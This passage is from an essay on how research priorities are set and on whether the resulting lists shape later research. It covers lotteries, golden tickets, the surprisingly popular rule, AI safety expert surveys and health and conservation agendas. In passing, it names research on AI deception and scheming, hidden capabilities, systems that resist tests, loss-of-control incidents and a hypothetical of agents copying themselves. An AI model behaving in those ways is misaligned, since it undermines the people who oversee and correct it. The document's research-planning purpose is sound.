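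A golden ticket gives the same kind of power to individuals. It lets each reviewer put one question on the list, or fund one proposal, whatever the others think. Denmark's Villum Foundation has given reviewers this kind of power in one of its grant programmes. In alignment, Manifund's regrantors already have a similar power.

Suppose ten reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of thinking that a particular question is the best on the list. The chance that at least one of them uses a ticket on it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the reviewers voted instead, the chance that at least six would pick it would be roughly one in 7,000.

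Reviewers with the same training tend to like the same questions, so ten tickets held by ten interpretability researchers would produce less variety than this calculation suggests. The tickets should go to people from different fields. Reviewers may also use them on their friends' ideas or their own speciality, so it makes sense to require a written justification and to exclude any question that the reviewer or a close colleague submitted.

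Reserved places and golden tickets change which questions get through, but there is little evidence on whether those questions turn out to be better. An organiser could help by labelling each question with how it got onto the list. If the questions chosen by ticket prove less useful after five years than those with high average scores, the organiser can drop tickets from the next exercise.

### Lotteries above a threshold

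A lottery is fairest when reviewers can tell good questions from bad ones but can't reliably rank the good ones. Yoshida and colleagues' results suggest this is often the case. Even with 55 raters, about five of the top 20 typically differed from the full group's list, so several places depended on who was on the panel.

An organiser could therefore accept the 15 questions with the highest scores and draw the last five places at random from the next 20, giving each of those a 25% chance. Question B might get in this way, since its mean of 3.5 would probably be enough to enter the draw. The most novel ideas might still score too low to enter. Lowering the cutoff for the draw would let more of them into it, along with more weak questions.

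The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional research. Reviewers decide only whether each proposal is suitable, and the council then chooses among the suitable ones at random. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed the scheme's applicants. Of the 126 who responded, 63% supported using a lottery for these grants, but only 40% supported it for other types. Most said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. The survey did not measure whether lotteries fund better research.

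The greatest advantage of a lottery for a priority-setting exercise may be that it allows a fair test of whether the list affects later research. Questions that win places in the draw should be no better on average than those that lose, so if researchers later do much more work on the winners, the list probably caused the difference. That evidence would be unusually clear, though an exercise might need to combine several years' draws to have enough questions to compare.

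### The "surprisingly popular" rule

One remedy is to ask raters to predict each other's answers as well as give their own. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, but those who say no expect to be outnumbered, because they can see why other people would get it wrong. The predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

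Here is the same calculation for a research question, with invented numbers. An organiser asks 100 raters whether the question belongs among the field's top priorities, and asks them to predict what percentage of raters will say yes.

| | Number of raters | Their average prediction of the yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 30 | 25% |
| Say no | 70 | 10% |

The average prediction is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 10% = 14.5%. The actual yes vote is 30%, about twice as high. A majority vote would reject the question, but the surprisingly popular rule would select it.

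Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged to be benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals, the largest improvement, but by only 14% on general knowledge. In the studies that measured confidence, the rule also made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by how confident people were. Asking raters how sure they are is therefore not a full substitute for the rule, since people who are wrong can be as confident as people who are right.

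The results for art are the closest to priority setting. Art professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess that any unfamiliar work was cheap. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of recognising it as expensive, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each person had sensibly allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so combining their votes counted that rarity many times. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed to rate a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%. Raters who know that most odd-sounding research questions lead nowhere might make the same collective mistake.

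Even so, the rule may not carry over to research priorities. It is proven only to select the best answer given the evidence that respondents have, under assumptions about how they reason. If nobody on the panel has relevant knowledge, the rule can't supply it. Prelec and colleagues argue that the rule also suits judgments without checkable answers, but the tests can't confirm this because every item in them had an answer that someone could check.

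A question may also be surprisingly popular for reasons unrelated to knowledge. If 30 members of a close-knit group all favour the same topic and nobody outside the group realises how many of them there are, that topic will get more votes than predicted. Raters could also cheat by predicting a low vote for their favourite. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for accurate predictions, which would discourage this.

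The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey already knew how their colleagues ranked broad research directions, so the rule would probably have changed little at that level. It might change more for specific questions, where researchers know less about what their colleagues think. The rule adds one prediction per question to the form, so an organiser with a long list should probably use it only for the 20 or 30 questions nearest the cut-off.

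## Expert surveys and Delphi studies already run on AI safety

The expert surveys and Delphi studies already run on AI safety use few of these remedies. They all also cover subjects outside alignment, such as cybersecurity and the misuse of AI. The closest to a ranking of alignment research is a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025).

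### How the IAPS survey worked

O'Brien and colleagues wanted their survey to show funders which technical research would reduce severe harm most for each extra dollar. Existing overviews described the field but didn't rank its parts. O'Brien and colleagues argued that without a ranking, money might go to the most visible laboratories at the expense of less-publicised work that would do more good. The survey was therefore partly meant to help neglected research.

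O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 research areas in 20 categories, starting mainly from the 2024 review of foundational challenges by Anwar and colleagues. About 15 experts suggested additions, removals and rewording, and a small group tried out the questionnaire. O'Brien's team left out governance and social research because they wanted to compare only technical work.

They invited 515 researchers, and 53 (about 10%) rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew, then gave their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5:

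- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, so the maximum is 25. These areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

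| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
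| Testing cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it 5. If one had given it 3 instead, the area's promise score would have dropped to 18.4 and it would have come sixth. The result for the area that actually came sixth, detecting capabilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, is better supported, because sixteen people rated it and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area.

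O'Brien and colleagues also present a top 15, which they describe as the areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions. The list is actually the 15 areas with the highest promise. Two of them averaged below 4 on tractability (3.86 and 3.50), and two areas that meet the rule are missing, including work on aligning AI with people who hold different values. The slip is minor, but a funder who wants to apply the rule would need the full results.

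Nine of the 15 concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Theories of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom. Every area in the multi-agent category ranked in the top 30.

Some of the report's conclusions go further than its data. O'Brien and colleagues call tests for dangerous capabilities undercapitalised, but the survey did not ask how much money each area already had. Their evidence from respondents is that five of the 31 who favoured these approaches wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people. They also take it as a strong sign of optimism that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. But the average respondent rated about ten areas, all in categories they chose themselves, so it would have been surprising if many had found none.

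### How the design treated neglected areas

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues listed a research area only if it appeared in the literature or a consulted expert suggested it. Respondents named 16 missing areas, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign that the list was incomplete. Nobody rated those 16, although they were probably the best place in the survey to look for neglected questions. The researchers could have asked all 53 respondents to score them in a short second questionnaire.

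The choice of whom to invite raised a similar problem. The team first invited lead authors whose papers it had picked as examples of work in each area. This is a sensible way to find people who know a subject, but an area with few papers has few authors to invite. The 515 invitations came to about five per area. With one person in ten responding, an area could expect about half a rating from its own invitees and depended on people in neighbouring areas for the rest. O'Brien and colleagues noticed the shortage and invited 45 more people in under-represented categories, but this didn't fill all the gaps.

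The ranking left out 29 areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. One accountability area was methods for preventing AI from concentrating power.

Another of the 29 was evaluations of automated AI research, which test how well AI can do AI research. The other three areas in its category had only three or four raters each, and all three finished in the top five. This area may have missed the ranking by a single response.

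O'Brien and colleagues reasonably left out averages based on one or two people, and they list all 29 in an appendix. But a reader who looks only at the ranking can't tell an area that experts thought unpromising from one that hardly any of them rated. A missing score also doesn't show that an area is neglected. Fairness has a large research community, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it and privacy may have been under-represented because so many respondents were machine-learning academics.

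Assigning areas differently would have avoided most of the gaps in the IAPS survey. Spread evenly, its 546 ratings would have given each of the 105 areas about five. In the conservation survey by Jucker and colleagues, each person scored ten randomly chosen questions, about as many as the average IAPS respondent rated. But random assignment would have brought in more ratings from people who knew little about an area. An organiser could compromise by letting respondents choose one category and then giving them a few areas that still need ratings.

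Because respondents chose which categories to rate, the ranking also compares the opinions of different groups of specialists. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that asking everyone about their own field would spread any favouritism evenly, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The three people who rated theories of deep learning gave those areas average importance scores between 2.00 and 2.67, while the seven who rated multi-agent security gave it an average of 4.57. The difference may be real, or multi-agent researchers may be more enthusiastic about their subject. Having some people rate both categories would help show which.

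The definition of tractability worked against slow or expensive research. O'Brien and colleagues based it on a budget of $10 million over two years because funders commonly make decisions on that scale, and they acknowledge that this disadvantages longer projects. For example, controlling access to a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the model) scored 4.75 for importance, behind only two other areas, but ranked 44th in promise because its tractability score was 2.75. Its importance would have been easy to miss without the separate table of areas with large gaps between importance and tractability.

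The formula does not include neglectedness. The word "additional" in the tractability statement partly accounts for it, but only for raters who knew what others were spending.

Comparing the importance scores with a count of papers gives better evidence of neglect than the promise score alone. The three multi-agent areas in the top 15 scored between 4.43 and 4.57 for importance, but less than 1% of the safety papers in Silva's count were about multi-agent safety. The foundations of interpretability scored only 3.38, while interpretability was one of the largest topics in that count. Still, seven ratings and a count of conference papers are limited evidence.

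### Where the experts disagreed

O'Brien and colleagues also published the ten areas with the most variable ratings. The first was building verifiable and robust AI architectures, which means designing systems so that people can prove things about how they will behave. The list also included two interpretability areas, one of which was the analysis of features and circuits inside a network, and four areas on protecting hardware and data centres.

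The area on verifiable architectures came 45th, with an average importance of 3.92 from 12 raters. The published variance, 2.63, makes it possible to work out more. Only two sets of scores fit both figures:

- seven 5s, two 4s, one 2 and two 1s
- eight 5s, three 2s and one 1.

At least seven people gave this area the highest possible score for importance, while at least three others thought it was unimportant. Those seven alone outnumber everyone who rated the first-placed area. Opinion on tractability was even more divided, with a variance of 2.97, so 45th place is a poor summary of what the group thought.

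O'Brien and colleagues did not collect reasons for the scores, and they suggest future interviews or workshops to explore them. They also advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many, because the sample was small and the coverage was uneven.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise, a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered risks instead of research. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited some directly or through colleagues, and others nominated themselves.

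The 24 risks came from a taxonomy by the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, after seeing charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For most questions, they rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

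To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Unlike a single score, this format lets an expert who expects little harm but sees a small chance of disaster record both.

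Experts answered once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The five most severe risks under business as usual were:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
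| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The risks differ far too little in mean severity for their order to be meaningful. Experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks, including inequality and environmental harm, and above 5% for all 24.

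These probabilities are averages of expert opinion and may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a good forecasting record, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. The averages also combine very different outcomes. One expert may have been thinking of $100 billion in fraud and another of a million deaths, and both would count as "catastrophic".

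The experts also rated who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. They mostly named users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments or regulators as the most responsible. Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale, with 81% of ratings reaching consensus where the median was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

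Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree about the extremes and differ in the middle. This pattern comes partly from the consensus rule, which required more than 60% of experts to give exactly the median rating. On a five-point scale, a median of 5 means that at least half of the experts chose 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur when far fewer chose 3.

In a separate question, everyone chose the three risks that worried them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question and 20th on severity, so the same panel can rank risks quite differently depending on the question.

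### What a fixed list of risks can reveal

Comparing a ranking of known risks with existing research can help people find neglected questions. For example, the Delphi panel put centralisation of power among the most severe risks, but too few people in the IAPS survey rated methods for preventing it for those methods to receive a score. This doesn't prove that the research is missing, since some of it may be in law or political science, but it is a good reason to build an evidence map.

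The organiser would still have to turn the risk into a question that somebody could study, such as "Can an outside auditor tell whether a widely used model secretly favours the company that trained it?" The ranking doesn't help with this step. A severe risk may also need a law or an enforcement budget more than another study, and the ranking doesn't show where research could help, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was.

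The panel could not add risks to the list, and the taxonomy summarises published frameworks, so a problem that nobody had written about would be missing. A newly discovered problem might fit an existing category, but the category's score would not identify it. For example, if experts were worried about a new way for AI agents to copy themselves, the score for dangerous capabilities might rise without anyone knowing why. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing an ordinary chatbot.

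Even a risk on the list can be impossible to rate properly. The 24 risks included harm to AI systems themselves, in case some of them can suffer. But the severity scale described harm to people and institutions, and the potentially vulnerable groups were all human. Experts were told to adapt the scale. Their ratings alone would have made this look like an ordinary low-priority risk, but their comments showed that they found the scale difficult to adapt. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the risk out of their main charts and warned readers that its low ratings did not mean it was unimportant.

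Those comments may be more useful than the ranking for finding missing questions. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so an organiser could collect from the reasons every remark about something the categories didn't cover or an expert didn't know. Another Delphi study could ask for such remarks directly in the first round and add the best ones to the list before the second.

### Agendas from conferences and workshops

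Other groups have produced lists of research priorities mainly by meeting. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* around a one-day conference in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including China and the United States, attended. Among them were AI company staff, academics and government officials.

A planning committee of eight prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence, and from more than a dozen existing agendas and frameworks. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The result covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release, but does not rank these topics.

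Tegmark and colleagues designed the document to collect points of broad consensus. That makes sense for finding research on which rival companies and countries might cooperate. It is less useful for finding neglected questions, because the document would leave out any topic that a few participants thought vital and the others rejected.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI Security Priorities* as a joint project of the research organisation RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They interviewed experts from industry, government and civil society about what the field should do, then held a workshop to refine and score the answers. More than 20 people contributed. Starting with interviews let experts raise subjects before anyone had fixed the list.

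The agenda has separate top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first on the importance list, and a shared collection of security tools and guidance came first on the other. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. Multiplying the two scores, as IAPS did, would have moved some of these priorities down the list. Many entries are policies or services, so a researcher would have to work out what needs studying.

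Irregular also had a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop, and the second-ranked item for cost-effectiveness was specifications for high-quality security testing, a service Irregular sells. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict in detail, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had influenced the method or the recommendations. These were good precautions, but it would have been safer to have people with no stake design the scoring.

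The US National Academies held a two-day meeting on AI security in April 2026 at the request of the National Science Foundation, a government research funder. According to the programme, *Securing AI Systems* (National Academies, 2026), the organisers chose the panel subjects, such as threat modelling and AI agents. After most panels, people in the room and online could raise other points. The discussion of research priorities came in the 50-minute final session, and the programme included no scoring.

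| Exercise | Who took part | Where the items came from | Ranking | Record of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS survey | 53 researchers | Mainly an existing review, revised after consultation | By promise | Variance for the most and least agreed areas |
| Delphi study | 272 experts | A taxonomy of published risks | By severity | Spread of ratings, with anonymous reasons |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | More than 100 conference participants | Existing reports and agendas, revised after comments | None | None planned, since it sought broad consensus |
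| RAND and Irregular agenda | More than 20 experts | Interviews | Two top tens | Ranks only in the top-ten tables |
| National Academies meeting | Invited panels and an open audience | Panel topics and discussion | None at the meeting | Depends on the paper still to come |

These exercises share sources and participants. The Singapore draft drew on the review by Anwar and colleagues that supplied much of the IAPS list, and on the taxonomy that the Delphi study used. Some people also took part in several of the exercises. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research attended the 2025 Singapore conference, co-wrote the RAND and Irregular agenda, and gave feedback on the IAPS survey. A topic that appears in several of these documents may therefore reflect one group's opinion, as with agenda posts and funders' calls.

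### Later editions and other follow-up

Only the Singapore Consensus has clearly had a second edition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) followed another conference, held in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. It makes society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth main area, whereas the 2025 edition treated it as a small part of control. It also gives new emphasis to the safety of open-weight models and to overseeing AI systems that can recognise or resist tests.

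The new edition attributes these changes to events since 2025, such as the growth in cyberattacks and sexual abuse images made with AI. Annual revision is evidently frequent enough to respond to problems that have already caused harm. The main updates in the summary include no research prompted by the first edition, so they don't help in judging that edition's effect on later research.

IAPS does not appear to have repeated its survey, though O'Brien and colleagues wanted to explore a continuously updated version. They noted that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had raised new challenges between the end of the survey and its publication. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an expert survey on AI and national security from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), also went out of date. Its lead author said that recent incidents involving loss of control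 of leading models had all happened after the survey closed.

The National Academies meeting is supposed to lead to a paper on research priorities and gaps, according to *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026). That paper, the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, was still in progress in August. The National Academies also published a separate report on AI and cybersecurity in June, but *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) describes the report's main message as a call for better security practices across society. The Delphi study and the RAND and Irregular agenda came out only in June and July 2026, so it's too soon to expect much research in response to either.

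## What happened to priority questions after publication

Most of the AI lists are too new to judge, but conservation and health research have lists that are ten or more years old. Few organisers went back to check on theirs. In *‘It's Powerful’ The impact of involving children and young people*, Postma, Luchtenberg and colleagues (2024) reported that only 14% of the research agendas on children's health that young people helped to write described any plans for after publication. The 15 researchers and three young people they interviewed, who had worked on such agendas, could not say what research had followed.

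### The 100 conservation questions after ten years

By July 2016, 229 papers had cited the list of 100 conservation questions that Sutherland's group published in 2009. Jucker and colleagues found that only 70 of them cited the list to justify research on one of its topics. Another 104 cited it for the general point that conserving biodiversity is important, and 32 contained lists of their own.

Seventy papers is very few compared with the amount of work on those topics. Jucker and colleagues estimated that an average question had 53 relevant review articles from 2009 onwards, or about 5,300 for the whole list, counting a review once for each question it covers. Each review also summarises many ordinary papers, so most people who studied these questions evidently didn't cite the list. It may have influenced some of them indirectly, for example through a funder who had read it.

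Jucker and colleagues also compared the number of reviews on each question with the relevance scores from their 222 raters. The correlation was 0.29, so relevance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in effort. Twenty-one questions had a relevance–effort gap, meaning high relevance and low effort. This count is weak evidence of neglect because it mostly depends on the cut-offs. If relevance and effort were unrelated, splitting both near the middle would leave about 25 of the 100 questions with a gap. With a correlation of 0.29, it would leave about 20.

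Questions about fresh water were among the highest for relevance but tended to have few reviews. A separate search of recent papers found 72% more on conserving marine biodiversity than on conserving freshwater biodiversity. Three of the five questions with the fewest reviews were about the impacts of conservation measures.

The raters' tendency to favour familiar topics may have distorted the relevance scores. Questions about new technology, such as nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms, scored by far the lowest for familiarity and also had notably low relevance scores. Jucker and colleagues think this was because the raters didn't know the topics. They doubt that conservationists think technology has little to offer, since drones and gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) were already attracting a lot of interest.

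This makes the correlation of 0.29 hard to interpret. Researchers may be working on the most important questions, or they may hear most about heavily studied topics and rate them as important for that reason. Jucker and colleagues raise both possibilities but can't separate them. An organiser could test the second explanation by giving a random half of the raters a short briefing on every question. If the briefing raised the scores of obscure questions more than those of well-known ones, unfamiliarity had probably lowered the obscure questions' scores.

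The assessment also can't show whether the list changed anyone's research, because Jucker and colleagues did not compare work on the listed questions with work on the ones Sutherland's group had rejected, or with how much work the same topics were getting before 2009.

### How many James Lind Alliance priorities led to research

When Staley and colleagues studied the James Lind Alliance partnerships in 2019, they knew of no formal audit of how many top-ten questions had received funding. A later dissertation, which Tatum describes in *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, audited 525 questions that a University of Oxford project on top tens from 2016 to 2020 had already classified. Of these, 17% had led to funded research. The figure was 45% when other follow-on work was included, such as a funder's brief asking for proposals.

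Questions nearer the top of a list were more likely to lead to funded research. So were questions that specified a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome, the four parts of a standard clinical trial question. Tatum also found that questions about evaluating treatments did better than others, and those are the easiest to write in this form. The form may therefore have appeared to help only because funders prefer treatment studies. If so, organisers would gain little by rewording a question about the causes of a disease.

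It's hard to say whether 17% is a good result. Nobody knows what share of similar questions get funding without appearing on a list, and the partnerships that published in 2020 had less time to find a funder than those that published in 2016.

Interviews give a better idea of what happens in between. Staley and colleagues spoke to 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships. Thirteen had led a partnership, and the others included patients, researchers and a funder. Any bias probably favoured the partnerships, because the Alliance's staff and advisers helped find interviewees and both interviewers had worked on partnerships.

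Yet Staley and colleagues heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority, or who had dropped a subject because it wasn't on a list. Researchers tended to use a top ten to strengthen the case for a study they already meant to do. Some said it gave them the confidence to keep applying for a grant. Only three interviewees were researchers who had worked with a published list, so this doesn't show that lists never change plans. But it fits the conservation citations. *More than a Top 10* (Staley and Crowe, 2019) suggests that funders may also use priorities to legitimise what they already planned.

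If that is typical, a list can help a neglected question that at least one capable researcher already wants to study, because the researcher can show the list to a funder. It will do much less for questions that nobody plans to study, which are probably the most neglected.

### What helped and what got in the way

Partnerships did better when an organisation kept working on the list after publication. One interviewee had led partnerships on eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. The eczema partnership had the support of the Eczema Society. Cellulitis can be a complication of many other conditions and had no organisation of its own, so there were too few people to keep working on its list.

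Charities could also help after a list was published. The MS Society helped research groups plan a clinical trial, which an American charity then paid for. Parkinson's UK joined Marie Curie and other charities in a call for research on incontinence, a problem that had appeared in several top tens. People who had invited funders to meetings during the exercise said this was not enough to influence the funders' decisions. They got more from working closely with funders afterwards.

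The Lyme disease partnership failed to recruit any clinical researchers, and seven years later no research in Britain had addressed its priorities, although there had been some interest from other countries. More publicity would probably not have helped, because the researchers who would have had to do the work had never accepted that it was needed. An alignment organiser in this position should look for researchers in another discipline or country before finalising the list, and ask them what they would need to start.

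Funding is also an incomplete measure of success. The partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss traced nine projects to its priorities. These included studentships and a feasibility study, which cost far less than a large trial but may be what a new subject needs. The tinnitus partnership found no clinical guidelines for children with the condition and brought professionals together to draft some.

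### Two lists in emergency medicine

Holliman and Saunders found that 60 of the 246 papers on their map of emergency care research in the Western Cape (24%) addressed at least one of the region's 26 priorities. The papers date from the five years up to the exercise that set those priorities, so they can't show whether researchers followed the list. The 24% shows a gap between what researchers had studied and what people working in emergency care wanted to know.

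Some gap of this kind is expected because people are less likely to call a subject a priority if research has already dealt with it. The gap was especially clear for staff welfare. Two of the five priorities with no papers were about the wellbeing of ambulance crews and of staff in emergency centres, and another priority, on burnout, had only one.

Holliman and Saunders also cite an earlier study, which found that 7% of emergency care papers from two universities in the region matched a set of national priorities from 2015. They see this as a reason to doubt the long-term value of lists that nobody revisits. The 7% figure is more relevant to uptake than the 24%, but it would show a failure only if the papers came out well after the list. The two percentages aren't comparable, because a long list of broad priorities will match more papers than a short list of narrow ones.

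Paediatric Emergency Research UK and Ireland (PERUKI), a research network, reports a much better result. It surveyed its own members and published a list of priorities in 2015, which became the basis of its research programme. Sloane, Waterfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* that studies across several hospitals have now addressed most of those priorities. They cite, among other studies, a trial of two drugs for prolonged seizures, and they credit this research with helping to update national guidelines.

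The most likely reason for the difference is that PERUKI's members both chose the questions and ran the studies. They had access to patients in many hospitals, and a shared list may have helped them agree on which study to do next.

This is still the network's own account, and it doesn't include a question-by-question tally. A study can also address a question without answering it. Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that the members may have had research agendas of their own. If members listed studies they were already planning, the network would have completed much of the list even without publishing it.

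The 2015 exercise also left out patients and parents. When PERUKI made a new list using the James Lind procedure, the top ten included the effects of overcrowding on children's safety and better communication with families. Researchers are more likely to study questions from a list they wrote themselves, but such a list is less likely to contain questions they have overlooked.

### Why a list's impact is hard to measure

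Research on a listed question may increase because of the list, because the whole field is growing, or because interest in the question was already growing, which may be why it was listed. In 2008, Iran's health ministry and 40 medical universities set national research priorities for 2009 to 2013. *Iran's research prioritization* (Fakhri, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) compared the clinical trials that started in that period with those from the previous five years. It covered ten priorities for communicable diseases and ten for non-communicable diseases.

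| | 2004–2008 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All trials on non-communicable diseases | 648 | 4,024 |
| Trials on the ten priorities | 211 (32.6%) | 1,322 (32.8%) |
| All trials on communicable diseases | 64 | 243 |
| Trials on the ten priorities | 40 (62.5%) | 137 (56.4%) |

Trials on the non-communicable priorities rose more than sixfold, but trials on other non-communicable diseases rose just as fast, so the priorities' share didn't change. An organiser who counted only the priority trials would have missed this and declared the list a success. Much of the growth may reflect better records, since Iran's trial registry opened only in 2008. The share for communicable diseases fell, but with only 64 trials in the earlier period, this could easily be chance.

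Looking at individual priorities can be just as misleading, because both defenders and critics of the list can find an example that suits them. The share of communicable-disease trials that dealt with hospital-acquired infections rose from 9.4% to 23.0%, while the share on leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that was also a priority, fell from 18.8% to 2.9%.

The Iranian comparison does not prove that the list had no effect. The final version came out in 2010, too late to influence trials that began in 2009, and without the list the share of trials on priority topics might have fallen. Entries such as "cancer" and "diabetes" were also so broad that researchers could match them without changing their work. Fakhri and colleagues suggest that broad national priorities need more detailed lists under them.

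One group counted the papers published after it set priorities for research on tuberculosis in people with HIV, but could not clearly attribute them to its list, according to Irvine, Armstrong and colleagues (2018) in *Setting Global Research Priorities in Pediatric and Adolescent HIV*. For their own exercise, Irvine and colleagues mapped recent, current and planned studies on the highest-ranked questions. They suggest repeating the map after five to ten years, and planned to ask funders and researchers how they had used the priorities. Repeating the map would show what had changed, but not why. Asking people would address the causes directly, though some might credit the list out of politeness and others might have forgotten where they got an idea.

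### Comparing listed questions with near misses

A better test would compare questions that made the list with questions that narrowly missed it. Researchers could do this now with the James Lind partnerships' published shortlists. The question ranked 11th is probably about as important and as topical as the one ranked 10th. If interest in both was growing regardless of the list, both should get more research. If the questions just inside the top ten later received clearly more funding than those just outside it, that would be good evidence that making the list helped.

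Suppose funders support 17% of top-ten questions but only 7% of questions that narrowly missed the top ten. A place in the top ten probably accounts for the difference of ten percentage points. If funders support 17% of both groups, a place in the top ten made no difference.

The comparison could still mislead in two ways. Publishing the shortlist may help the near misses, which would make the top ten look less effective than it was. Funders with a fixed budget may also move money from near misses to listed questions, which would make the top ten look effective even though total research had not changed.

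A fair comparison also needs many questions. Suppose the true rates are 17% for listed questions and 12% for near misses. Comparing the questions ranked 9th and 10th with those ranked 11th and 12th in 50 partnerships would give 100 in each group. The standard error of the difference would be about five points, as large as the effect. Comparing each top ten with the next ten would give 500 in each group and cut the standard error to about 2.2 points. But a question ranked first may differ greatly from one ranked 20th, and Tatum found that rank and funding are correlated even within top tens. Researchers could allow for this by estimating how funding declines with rank and checking for a sudden drop between 10th and 11th place.

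One alignment exercise would have too few questions for this comparison, so several organisers would need to record their results in the same way. Each should keep the full ranking, the wording of every shortlisted question and a count of existing work on the day of publication. These records take little effort to make at the time and are almost impossible to reconstruct later. The comparison would be fairer if the organisers had filled the last few places by lottery.

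### An owner for the list

Staley and Crowe advise partnerships to settle at the start who will own the list, who will decide how to use it, who will be accountable for what happens next and how they will pay for that work. Some partnerships left this until the end, when their funding had run out and the people involved were exhausted. Persuading funders takes different skills from running a survey, and often needs someone senior.

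The owner should keep a public record of each question's progress. Two of the patients Staley and colleagues interviewed had found it hard to learn what happened to their partnership's priorities, and nobody was clearly responsible for telling them. For a small alignment exercise, paying one person for a day a week over two years might be enough. If the budget can't cover this, the organisers should probably run a smaller survey.

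Publishing a paper does not replace this work. Journals rejected some partnerships' papers because they did not regard a list of priorities as new knowledge. Journals can also be slow. PERUKI finished its new list in September 2024, and the paper came out in June 2026. In alignment, several generations of models could appear during such a delay, so organisers should put the list online as soon as it is ready.

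### A committed funder

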